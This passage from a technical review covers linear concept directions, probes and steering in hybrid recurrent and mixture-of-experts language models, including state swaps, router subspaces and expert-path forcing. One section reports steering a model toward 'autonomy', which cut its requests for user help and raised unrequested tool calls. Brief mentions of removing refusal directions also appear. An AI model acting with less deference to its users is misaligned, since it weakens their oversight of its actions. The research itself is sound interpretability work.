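All three sets of measurements can be correct if the state has a large part that is similar for every text and a smaller part that depends on the content:

$$s_t = m + c_t$$

Cosine similarity mostly reflects the common part $m$, which explains the figure of 0.9999. Under the Jacobian lens, $m$ adds roughly the same vector to the readout for every prompt, so it cannot explain why "Seattle" ranks first in one prompt and not in others. Young trains the autoencoders on the state minus its average, which removes most of $m$.

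The studies also read $c_t$ in different ways. Wang and Reid's lens weights each state coordinate by how the model uses it, and they looked for a concept in every layer. Young tested single writes, mostly in a few heads. Wagh and Singh weighted all 16 numbers in a channel equally, which can cancel content that the model's own readout would recover.

Other differences could also matter. Mamba-2 2.7B is about 20 times the size of Mamba-130M and may represent more concepts. The lens looks for concepts with one-word names, while grammaticality is a property of a whole sentence and was hard to read from Mamba-130M by any method.

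A better test would probe the full state of Mamba-130M on the same sentences, keeping all 16 numbers in each channel. It would subtract the average state, rescale each coordinate and use shuffled labels to check for overfitting. If a probe could then detect grammaticality, the original failure would have come from how Wagh and Singh processed the state. If the probe still failed but one on the token outputs succeeded, the final state probably doesn't encode grammaticality linearly, even though other concepts are readable there.

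## What attention and recurrence each carry in hybrid models

In a purely recurrent model, any information in the residual stream about distant tokens must come from the recurrent state. In a hybrid, it can also come from the KV cache, because attention layers read from the cache and add their results to the same residual stream as the recurrent layers. A probe or a difference in means on the residual stream measures only the total. If it finds a direction for French, it cannot show whether the information about the language came from the cache or the recurrent state.

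### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, used a method they call split-prefill to separate the two memories in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the KV cache and the recurrent states. They split each prompt into a context and a query. The model read the context, which filled both memories. They then kept both, only the KV cache, or only the recurrent states, and let the model process the query as usual.

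Two of the tasks required exact retrieval, one of a value from a dictionary of 15–30 entries and the other of an item at a numbered position in a list. In the language task, the context included an instruction to answer only in a certain language, and the query was an ordinary question in English. In the persona task, the context described a character such as a pirate, and another language model judged whether the answer matched the character. The table gives the scores.

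| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both memories | KV cache only | States only | Falcon-H1-3B, both memories | KV cache only | States only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary value | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| List item | 100% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Output language | 97% | 1% | 70% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Persona | 69% | 14% | 49% | 71% | 6% | 28% |

The hybrid models needed the KV cache for exact retrieval and relied almost entirely on the recurrent states to maintain the output language. Persona also depended more on the states than on the cache, although Falcon-H1-3B lost over half of its persona score without the cache.

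A hybrid model normally updates both memories together, so dropping one creates a condition that never occurs in normal use. Some of the losses could come from this mismatch rather than from missing information. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also used state-swap, in which both memories come from real contexts. They wrote two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, and combined the KV cache from one with the recurrent states from the other. When asked for a dictionary value, both models gave the value from the context that supplied the cache, in the language specified in the context that supplied the recurrent states, in at least 99% of answers.

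Most of the other hybrids tested behaved similarly. In Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters, the states alone preserved the output language 77% of the time and the cache alone never did. The exceptions were larger Falcon-H1 models. In the 34-billion-parameter version, persona survived better with the cache (33%) than with the states (18%), and only about 72% of the answers from mixed memories had the expected combination. Falcon-H1's design, which runs attention and recurrence in parallel, does not alone explain the difference, because the 3-billion-parameter version shares it and was not an exception.

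The KV cache contains the language instruction, even though the model does not use the cache to follow it. Afendulev and colleagues asked models which language they were supposed to use. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name, such as "French", 90% of the time and its native name, such as "Français", 5%. With only the states, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95%. The pattern was much weaker in Falcon-H1-3B, which gave the native name more often with the cache than with the states.

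Anyone repeating these experiments needs to check that the model uses the restored states, because many public implementations ignore them without an error message when the model processes the query in one piece. This software fault would otherwise look like evidence that recurrence carries nothing. In one model, restoring the states initially changed no vocabulary scores, but after a fix, the largest change was 12.1.

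### False recognition from the recurrent state

States that cannot return a particular word might still retain what the words were about. To test this, Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether a related but absent word, such as "sleep", was on the list. With only the states, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. Falcon-H1-3B did so 45% of the time for related words and almost never for unrelated ones. With only the KV cache, the error rates for related words were 0% and 5%, respectively.

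A linear code with overlapping directions could produce these errors. Suppose a model's states return the sum of nine unit vectors, one for each word on a list of related words, and the vectors for any two related words have a dot product of 0.3. A word on the list then has a dot product of $1 + 8 \times 0.3 = 3.4$ with the sum. "Sleep", which is related to the nine words but not on the list, has $9 \times 0.3 = 2.7$, and an unrelated word has about 0. A model that accepted any word above 2 would wrongly accept "sleep". Afendulev and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other codes could produce the same errors.

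Another test used lists that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight" and asked about "sunlight". With only the states, Qwen3.5-4B accepted such words 32% of the time, compared with 18% or 5% when only one of the two halves had appeared. Afendulev and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the states retain the parts of words but not which parts belong together. The evidence is weak because the model accepted only 53% of the words that were on the list. Qwen3.5-27B accepted the recombined words equally often whether one or both halves were on the list. It also accepted related words such as "sleep" 29% of the time with either memory.

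### From the source of a behaviour to a direction

Swapping a whole memory shows where a behaviour comes from, but not whether the memory stores the language as a direction, a magnitude code or something else. Afendulev and colleagues limit their claim to what each memory causes the model to do and leave probing to later work.

Their swap could be combined with a difference in means to connect the two questions. Let $h_{FG}$ be the average residual vector at the end of the query when the KV cache comes from a context that requests French and the states come from one that requests German, and define $h_{FF}$, $h_{GF}$ and $h_{GG}$ in the same way. The contribution of each memory is the average effect of changing it while the other stays fixed:

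$$d_{\text{cache}} = \tfrac12\big[(h_{FF}-h_{GF}) + (h_{FG}-h_{GG})\big]$$

$$d_{\text{state}} = \tfrac12\big[(h_{FF}-h_{FG}) + (h_{GF}-h_{GG})\big]$$

The directions $d_{\text{state}}$ and $d_{\text{cache}}$ add up exactly to the ordinary difference in means, $h_{FF} - h_{GG}$. Researchers could add each one to the residual stream during a normal run. If the output language is a direction that the states supply, $d_{\text{state}}$ should change the language, while $d_{\text{cache}}$ and random directions with the same side effects should not. The output of a linear probe trained on normal runs should also match the states when the states and cache conflict. If it matches the cache, the probe probably detects the instruction rather than the language the model is about to write in.

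One could test whether the states themselves encode the language linearly by adding the average difference between "French" and "German" states to them instead of replacing them. Paulo and colleagues used this kind of edit to make RWKV-v5 write a story in French, but they tried it on only one pair of prompts, and RWKV-v5 has no attention.

Measuring directions at the output of each layer would complement the swap. *Steering at the Source* (2026) did this for personas in dense transformers. The persona direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, then sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B). In a hybrid, the same measurement would show whether attention or recurrent layers write the direction. The swap would still be needed, because an attention layer can pass on information that a recurrent layer wrote into the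 residual stream at an earlier token. Bosco and Srinivasan found that removing a refusal direction in the hybrid Zamba2-7B had a stronger effect at the Mamba output than at the attention output, which hints that recurrence matters more for refusal.

### How recurrent layers form attention's query

Recurrent layers also contribute to exact retrieval, even though the values come from the KV cache. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first becomes available at attention layer 19. They ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the outputs of the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before layer 19 from the first prompt into the second, at the last token only. The model then answered the first prompt's question 99% of the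 time. Copying the outputs of any other group of recurrent layers had no such effect.

These three layers mainly affect the query that attention uses to search the cache. When Zeng and colleagues recomputed the attention scores with a query formed without the layers, the preference for the right entry fell from 5.45 to 1.36 on a logarithmic scale. With keys formed without them, it fell only to 4.80. Copying the layers' recurrent states redirected 99% of the answers, while copying only their input at the last token redirected none. The states therefore encode which key the question was about, although they do not seem to supply the value.

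Zeng and colleagues copied whole vectors and did not isolate a direction. However, the design of attention implies some linearity. Apart from scaling and an adjustment for position, a head with query matrix $W_Q$ gives dictionary entry $i$, with stored key $k_i$, the score

$$\text{score}_i = \big(W_Q\,\text{Norm}(h)\big)\cdot k_i = \text{Norm}(h)\cdot\big(W_Q^\top k_i\big)$$

Each stored key defines a direction in the residual stream, and the head attends most to the entry whose direction has the largest dot product with the current vector. If a head reliably attends most to the right entry, the queried key is linearly readable from the current vector. But these directions depend on the keys in the prompt, so a key such as "mango" may not have the same direction in every prompt.

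Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the representation transfers between Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5 and Mamba-2 in IBM's Granite 4.0. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations without changing either model's weights. They then used the maps to copy one model's output into the other, or to run one model's recurrent layers inside the other.

| From | To | Answers redirected by the copied output | Accuracy with replacement layers | Accuracy with the layers removed |
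|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 98% | 92% | 1% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91% | 95% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 99% | 94% | 0% |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 83% | 46% | 35% |

For the replacement test in the last row, they stopped Qwen3.5-9B after layer 19, where its own layers reach only 75%. In the other three rows, replacing the layers with a simple linear map of each token's activation gave at most 28%, so the transferred layers do more than pass information through.

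The transfer is good evidence that the two kinds of model represent the queried key in linearly related ways. It is weaker evidence that either representation is a set of directions, because a linear map preserves the relative sizes of vectors that share a direction and would therefore also transfer a magnitude code.

### Retrieval from recurrent memory

Probes provide more direct evidence of linearity. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) used questions that require two lookups. For example, the prompt states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and asks where the ball is. The model must find "Alice" before it can find "garden". In all twelve models tested, which included transformers and hybrids, a linear probe could read the intermediate key (here, "Alice") from the residual stream.

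Kale and colleagues tested where the model uses the key by copying the last token's residual vector, one layer at a time, into a prompt with different facts. A vector containing the key should make the model give Alice's location in the new prompt, while one already containing the answer should make it produce "garden" again. In Nemotron-H, the probe first detected the key at attention layer 29. The key's effect on the answer grew until layer 40, the last attention layer, and then disappeared as the answer replaced it. Swapping the outputs of recurrent layers before layer 40 partly changed which person attention looked up, so these layers help carry the key forward.

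After layer 40, the probe could still read the key, but copying the vector no longer made the model look up Alice's location. A concept's direction can therefore remain readable after the model has finished using it, and steering along it at that depth could fail.

Kale and colleagues also tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer by replacing their states with states from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the odds toward the new location. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where the odds of the new location over the old one rose by a factor of 2.7. The model's first choice usually stayed the same, because attention had already made the old location much more likely. When they left out the last attention layer's update, the share of prompts in which the new location became the first choice rose by 22 percentage points.

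This result qualifies the claim by Afendulev and colleagues that the model cannot retrieve specific items from the recurrent state. Their test covered different models and counted only exact answers, so it would miss a change in an answer's probability. Recurrent retrieval in hybrids seems weak and inconsistent across models. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 showed the effect, but its parent model, Nano-12B-v2, did not. In Nemotron-H, retrieval worked for places but not for numbers.

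### Steering a hybrid's residual stream

Steering can work in a hybrid model even if researchers don't know whether attention or recurrence supplied the direction. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a hybrid mixture-of-experts model, in 50 scenarios where it could use tools or ask the user for help. For each of five traits, Yap trained a linear probe on sparse autoencoder features, then summed the features' directions, weighted by the probe, to get a direction in the residual stream.

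The autonomy direction had the largest effect. At a multiplier of 2, average requests for help fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10, an increase of about one standard deviation. Above a multiplier of 5, the model stopped calling tools. The five directions mostly changed whether the model acted by itself or deferred to the user, so this is not evidence of five separately controllable traits.

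Two of the directions came from the same autoencoder and had almost equal probe accuracy, with $R^2$ of 0.792 for eagerness to use tools and 0.795 for willingness to take risks. The tool-use direction increased tool use by 0.39 standard deviations, but the risk-taking direction only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. As in dense transformers, a direction that predicted a behaviour did not always steer it.

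Steering toward autonomy had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was generating text. Applying it only to the prompt, at a multiplier of 2, raised the number of other tool calls by 0.61 standard deviations. Yap concludes that the model commits to a behaviour while reading the prompt and carries that commitment forward in its recurrent states. The data fit the claim about the prompt but don't establish that the recurrent states carry the commitment, because editing the prompt's residual stream also changes the keys and values in later attention layers. An experiment could separate the two explanations by combining the KV cache from a steered run with the recurrent states from an unsteered run of the same prompt, and then doing the reverse.

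The steering results of Sadeghi and Becker for Qwen3.5-9B and of Wang and Reid for Nemotron 3.5 also come from hybrids.

### Very large activations and the difference in means

The layout of a hybrid can also affect how well a difference in means measures a concept. Language models often have a few activations that are far larger than the rest, mostly at "sink" tokens, which attract a large share of attention whatever their content. The first token is usually a sink, and punctuation marks and common words such as "the" can be too. In dense transformers, these large activations persist through most of the middle layers. Su and colleagues found that in hybrids they peak just before each attention layer. The pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters.

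The values fall further between attention layers when fewer layers use attention. In 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrids, they fell to about 18% of the neighbouring peaks when one layer in twelve used attention, and to about 78% when one in three did. In Nemotron-H-8B, the largest entry between peaks averaged about 245 at the sink token and about 20 at two other tokens.

A value of this size can dominate a difference in means. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first is 245 at the first token of a text and 0 at every other token. The second is 1 at every token of a French text and −1 at every token of an English text. If the French texts have 10 tokens and the English texts have 20, the averages over all tokens are

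$$\text{French: } (24.5,\ 1), \qquad \text{English: } (12.25,\ -1), \qquad d = (12.25,\ 2)$$

The direction mostly measures text length. An English text with 10 tokens averages (24.5, −1), which $d$ classifies as French. Steering with $d$ rescaled to length 2 would move the language coordinate by only 0.32, whereas the correct direction, (0, 2), would move it by 2. Texts of equal length can have the same problem if one group contains more punctuation and therefore more sink tokens.

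Su and colleagues did not measure concept directions, so it is unclear how often this happens. It should matter most for averages taken over all tokens just before an attention layer. Yap avoided much of the problem by measuring the traits only at the last token of each prompt.

Large values also weaken steering at the sink tokens themselves, because each layer divides its input by the root mean square of the entries. In a vector of 4,096 numbers that are otherwise about 1 in size, a single entry of 245 raises the root mean square from 1 to about 4. The next layer therefore receives an added direction at about a quarter of its usual strength.

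Researchers can leave sink tokens out of the average, match texts by length and punctuation, or set the affected coordinates of the direction to zero. Zeroing those coordinates in the activations instead would damage the model. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates of the first token before every attention layer, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4% across six Gated DeltaNet hybrids. In two of the models, they deleted four random coordinates as a comparison, and retrieval accuracy stayed close to normal.

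## Concept directions and expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts based on the residual stream. A concept direction can therefore affect the output by changing which experts the router chooses, as well as by being part of the input those experts process.

The router scores expert $i$ by the dot product $r_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the token's residual vector and $r_i$ is the router's weight vector for that expert. Each $r_i$ works like a linear probe that the model has trained for its own use. Expert $i$ scores higher than expert $j$ whenever

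$$(r_i - r_j)\cdot h > 0$$

so the choice between two experts is a linear classification of $h$. If a router always gave French tokens a higher score for one expert and English tokens a higher score for another, a linear probe at that layer could tell the languages apart perfectly.

### The part of an activation that the router can read

Ye and colleagues used this linearity to split each residual vector into a router-visible part and a router-blind part. Let $R$ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors $r_i$, so that the scores are $R^\top h$. Its singular value decomposition, keeping only the non-zero singular values, is

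$$R = V \Sigma U^\top$$

The columns of $V$ have length one, are at right angles to each other, and span the same subspace as the router's weight vectors. Projecting $h$ onto that subspace gives the visible part, and the remainder is the blind part:

$$h^{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - VV^\top h$$

Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, the blind part contributes nothing to any score:

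$$R^\top h^{\text{blind}} = U\Sigma\,(V^\top h - V^\top V V^\top h) = 0$$

For example, suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and a router has two experts, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). A token at (2, 1, 5) gets scores of 2 and 3, so the router selects the second expert. The visible part is (2, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 doesn't affect either score, but the selected expert still receives the new number as input.

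Qwen3-30B-A3B has a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and 128 experts per layer. The part visible to the router therefore has at most 128 dimensions, or 6% of the total, and the blind part has at least 1,920. gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 dimensions and 32 experts per layer, so its visible part is at most 1.1% of the total.

### What each part encodes

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, using about 2 million tokens of web text. They trained probes to predict the text's language and each token's identity and position. In every layer of all six models, the blind part contained more of this information than the visible part, and the gap was largest in the middle layers.

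Some of the gap must come from size, because Qwen3's blind part has 15 times as many dimensions as its visible part. Comparing the visible part with a random subspace of the same size would be fairer, but Ye and colleagues do not report this comparison. Size alone doesn't explain why the gap is wider in the middle layers, since each part has about the same number of dimensions in every layer.

They also trained probes to predict which expert would get the highest score.

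| Input to the probe | Top expert in the same layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | 65–75% |

The blind part predicts the current layer's expert two-thirds of the time, although it cannot influence the choice. The two parts are correlated, so a probe can infer something about one from the other. This is an unusually clear case of a probe reading information from a place where the model does not use it, because the algebra rules out any influence and makes a deletion experiment unnecessary.

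In the next layer, the blind part becomes the better predictor. Ye and colleagues conclude that the experts turn blind content into the signal that the next router uses. From one layer to the next, the blind parts had a cosine similarity of 0.75–0.90, while the visible parts were much less similar. They describe the visible part as a control signal that rotates from layer to layer.

This pattern can arise without much change in the residual stream. If two successive routers in Qwen3 read unrelated random subspaces of 128 dimensions, and the residual vector stays exactly the same between them, the expected similarity is about 128/2,048, or 0.06, for the visible parts and about 0.94 for the blind parts. The low similarity of the visible parts is therefore better evidence that successive routers read different directions than that the stored information rotates.

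Routers also put most of their weight on the largest coordinates. In Qwen3, a probe that used only the largest 2% of the coordinates, about 41 numbers, predicted the top expert 47–61% of the time, compared with 1–3% for a random 2%. This shows that the largest coordinates predict routing, but it doesn't establish Ye and colleagues' claim that they are causally sufficient to drive it. A direct test would set the other coordinates to zero and run the router again.

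### Why paths are more specific than experts

Each expert layer in gpt-oss-20b divides all tokens among 32 experts, so an expert that handles a reasonable share of them will inevitably process many unrelated concepts. Taking the top expert from each of nine successive layers gives one of $32^9$ (about 35 trillion) possible paths. A path can therefore be far more specific than any expert on it, especially if each router divides the tokens along different directions.

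Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their paths through layers 8–16 of this model. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. In Qwen3, the colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes, or marked a type in Python code.

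Dividing tokens nine times by almost any sensible rule would leave small groups of similar tokens. To see what the visible part adds, Ye and colleagues sorted the tokens in each layer into 32 clusters, separately by their visible parts, blind parts and full vectors, and then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable for all three. But a sample of ten tokens from a group contained an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when the groups were based on visible parts, compared with 1.1 for blind parts and 1.4 for full vectors. The blind groups mostly repeated a single word, while the visible groups collected different words with a similar function. Here too, a random subspace of the same size would be a useful control, since any projection onto 32 dimensions might make different words harder to tell apart.

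Unlike a concept direction, a routing path corresponds to a region of the residual stream in each layer, defined by a set of linear inequalities that the tokens on the path satisfy. A concept could correspond to such a sequence of regions with or without also having a single direction.

### Reading truth in mixture-of-experts models

The best evidence that ordinary linear probes work in these models comes from probes for whether a statement is true. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built pairs of short statements that differ only in the answer, for example one saying that a certain person served in the United States Army and the other saying the Marine Corps. They trained linear probes on the last token's activation at one layer, using up to a million labelled statements, and tested them on 36,000 others. They measured error as 1 minus the AUROC, so a perfect probe scores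 0 and chance is 0.5.

Within a family of dense models, they found that this error falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, in billions:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

This lets us compare a mixture-of-experts model with dense models from the same family. The mixture-of-experts model might be as easy to probe as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, or only as easy as a dense model with as many parameters as it activates for each token. Two of the five mixture-of-experts models that Wu and Wei tested belong to families with a fitted curve, and the last column is calculated from that curve.

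| Model | Measured error | Dense model of the total size | Dense model of the active size | Dense size with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 | about 13 billion |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 | about 15 billion |

Both models fall between the two predictions, so inactive parameters seem to help make truth readable even though they do not process the token. The Qwen estimate is less certain because the largest dense model on its curve has 9 billion parameters. The errors for the other three models were 0.092 (Kimi Linear), 0.058 (Nemotron 3 Nano) and 0.070 (Nemotron 3.5 Lightning).

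These errors do not show how much a non-linear probe could improve on a linear one. Wu and Wei tested this only in dense models, where replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the AUROC by an average of −0.001.

Tracing a truth direction back to its source is harder in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. A dense feed-forward network applies the same weights to the true and false versions of a statement, so any difference in its output comes from the difference in its input. A router can send the two versions to different experts, and then some of the difference in output comes from the experts' different weights. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports this problem in two Granite mixture-of-experts models. Its method for dividing each layer's contribution between attention and the expert layer carried over exactly, but its finer analysis of the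 computation inside a feed-forward network did not, because the paired statements no longer passed through the same network.

### Steering personas and refusal

Adding a direction to the residual stream can also steer mixture-of-experts models. Yap, for example, used this method to steer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B toward autonomy. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies refusal steering in both the residual stream and individual experts.

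Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied a larger set of concepts in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They compared gpt-oss-20b with the dense model Qwen3-8B on 53 traits. For each trait, they computed a difference in means between responses that showed the trait and responses that did not. They added it to the residual stream at multipliers of up to 2.5, and a language model graded the new responses from 0 to 100. The table gives the average increase in score at the highest multiplier across the layers they tried.

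| Group of traits | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as giving premature reassurance | 17 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| General, such as sarcasm and sycophancy | 19 | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching, such as playfulness | 8 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Agentic, such as resourcefulness | 9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The average for the general traits in gpt-oss-20b covers only 18 of them, because the model would not produce examples of the other one.

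Steering was weaker in gpt-oss-20b than in Qwen3-8B for every group, but the difference may be unrelated to experts. The two models come from different developers and were trained differently. Seven of the general traits were already strong in gpt-oss-20b before steering, compared with three in Qwen3-8B, which left less room for an increase. gpt-oss-20b also graded its own responses as well as Qwen3-8B's.

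### How a steering vector changes the routing

If steering is weaker in mixture-of-experts models, one possible reason is that the added vector disturbs the router. Adding $v$ to the router's input changes the scores by

$$R^\top(h+v) - R^\top h = R^\top v$$

Only the visible part of $v$ matters here, so the size of the change depends on the vector's direction as well as its length.

To get a sense of scale for Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppose each entry of $h$ is about 1 in size, so $h$ has length $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$. Suppose also that the router's 128 weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and that $v$ has length 9, a fifth of the length of $h$.

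- If $v$ points in a random direction, each score typically changes by $9/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.2$.
- If $v$ lies entirely in the visible part but is otherwise random, each score changes by about $9/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.8$.
- If $v$ points along one expert's weight vector, that expert's score rises by 9 and the others stay the same.

The model runs the eight experts with the highest scores. If the 128 scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the eighth and ninth highest differ by only about 0.06 on average. Adding even a random vector would therefore often replace the eighth expert, but replacing that expert matters least because it has the smallest weight of the eight. Adding a vector that lies mostly in the visible part can also replace experts with large weights.

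Adding a blind vector after the layer has rescaled its input leaves every score unchanged. Adding it earlier makes the residual vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks all the scores by the same proportion, about 2% in this example. For a router without offsets, this keeps the ranking the same and makes the experts' weights slightly more equal.

A vector that has no effect on one layer's router will affect a later one if it persists in the residual stream and successive routers read different directions. With 128 new directions per layer, 16 layers are enough to cover all 2,048 dimensions of Qwen3-30B-A3B's residual stream, and the model has 48 layers.

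### Steering without changing the routing

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, developed a steering method that leaves the routing almost unchanged. They build a steering vector $u$ from contrasting examples and subtract its visible part before adding it:

$$v = u - VV^\top u, \qquad R^\top v = 0$$

This protects the router in the layer they edit. Later layers process the edit and can turn it into changes that their own routers can read, so the method also corrects the input to many later routers. It runs the model once without steering to get a reference vector $h^0$. In the steered run, where the vector is $h'$, it keeps only the blind part of the difference:

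$$\tilde h = h^0 + (I - VV^\top)(h' - h^0)$$

When a model is steered by adding vectors, correcting the router's input keeps the router's scores the same as in the unsteered run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhang and colleagues added vectors in 30 of the 48 layers and corrected the router's input in 37. In the second half of Mixtral-8x7B's layers, the cosine distance between steered and unsteered scores reached 0.12 without these corrections, but with them it was below 0.00001 in most layers and never above 0.004.

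Tests of the method used Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and two Phi models. The truthfulness test used 200 questions to build the vectors and 200 others to check how often the model gave the true answer the highest probability. The fact-editing test used a separate vector for each of 200 facts. It checked whether the model came to prefer a chosen false answer and whether the model kept the original answer to a question about a related subject. The table gives averages over the six models.

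| Steering vector | True answer preferred | False answer preferred after edit | Related fact kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE, an earlier method without routing protection | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| Difference in means | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| Linear probe | 51.5% | 87.3% | 24.9% |
| Fisher discriminant | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| Difference in means, adjusted for each class's covariance | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

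The last four rows all use the routing protection. The best vector starts from the difference in means $d$ and transforms it with the covariance matrices of the positive and negative examples, in proportion to

$$\Sigma_+^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}\, d$$

The truthfulness results are good evidence that steering does not have to work by changing which experts are chosen. In all six models, a vector that could not affect the local router made true answers more likely, while the method kept later routing close to normal.

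The results provide less evidence about whether protecting the routing helps. For truthfulness and fact editing, Zhang and colleagues do not report results for the same vector without protection, so the improvement over RepE could come from better vectors. They made that comparison only for a third behaviour, where protection increased the effect in all six models.

Sadeghi and Becker found a different ranking of the vectors in their three models, where the difference in means steered truthfulness more strongly than the best probes did. The tests are hard to compare because Sadeghi and Becker matched directions by their side effects, while Zhang and colleagues chose a separate strength for each type of vector.

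Fact editing had large side effects. With the strongest vector, the model gave the original answer to 23% of the related questions, down from 85% before the edit. The vector seems mostly to promote the new answer wherever it might fit, rather than change what the model represents about one subject. Wang and Reid's edits had a similar problem when they made models write "Newton" instead of Newton's first name.

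Zhang and colleagues justify leaving the routing alone by arguing that it depends more on the topic of a request than on how the model responds. When they put a prefix that induces refusal before the requests, the routing diverged by only 0.01 for coding requests and 0.03 for translation requests. The divergence between coding and translation requests was 0.41. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of topic, because the first two figures compare the same words with and without the prefix, while coding and translation requests contain different words.

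### Forcing tokens onto an expert path

The opposite experiment changes the routing instead of the residual vector. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto chosen expert paths. To build a path for religion, for example, they ran the model on words such as "prayer" and "scripture" and recorded which expert most often ranked first in each layer. During generation, they added a constant, usually 8, to that expert's score in each steered layer. The router still chose the other seven experts. As a control, they raised a random expert's score by the same amount in each layer.

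Athmaram and colleagues first tested a change in format. After a colon that marks a type in Python code, the model normally writes a type such as "int". They forced the colon, and the tokens after it, onto the path that colons take in clock times. The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792, while the random path gave a share of 0.018. The outputs included strings such as "188108824081", which are not times, so the path seems to promote digits more than the idea of a clock time.

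The path for the concept of religion was built from Chinese words and tested on English ones, so that the model could not succeed by repeating the words that defined the path. On 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", it raised the total probability of English religious words to 7.1 times the level on the random path. On a second, separate list of words, the probability was 12.4 times as high. The religion path also raised the probability more than each of 30 different random paths did. A path for money raised the probability of money words by a factor of 3.6 but had no effect on the second list.

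The concept paths hardly changed the text. Money words made up about 1% of the words the model wrote, no more than with the random path. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits persist because each one makes another more likely, and that concept words do not have this effect. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%, which supports the claim about digits. Athmaram and colleagues did not run this test on concept words.

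The small size of the effect may be enough to explain the difference. The religion path raised the probability of religious words from 0.12% on the random path to 0.83%. A model sampling from these probabilities would write a religious word about once every 120 tokens, so short samples would rarely contain one.

In a test of nine concepts, the paths for religion and money had strong effects and the path for law had a weak one. The other six, for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time, had no reliable effect. Promoting the path for nature made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. Neither the frequency of a concept's words nor how distinct their vectors were from those of other concepts predicted which paths would work.

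### Whether the choice of expert matters

Adding 8 to an expert's score selects that expert and also greatly increases its weight in the layer's output. The top expert in Qwen3 normally has a weight of about 0.42, but the intervention raises the promoted expert's weight to about 0.96. The layer's output then comes almost entirely from that expert, which is far from how the layer normally operates.

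Athmaram and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at lower weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times the unsteered level, although the 95% interval was wide (1.44 to 9.82) and the effect on the separate word list was not statistically significant. At a weight of 0.125, which gives each of the eight experts an equal share, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability above the unsteered level at any weight. At full strength, the religion experts had 3.7 times the effect of other experts that the model uses as often, and 6.6 times that of other experts with outputs as large. The choice of expert therefore matters, but the effect depends on giving that expert a large weight.

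Results in other models were mixed. The last column gives the probability of religious words on the religion path relative to the random path.

| Model | Experts chosen per token | Concepts with their own path, of six | Effect of the religion path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1× |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3× |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2× |

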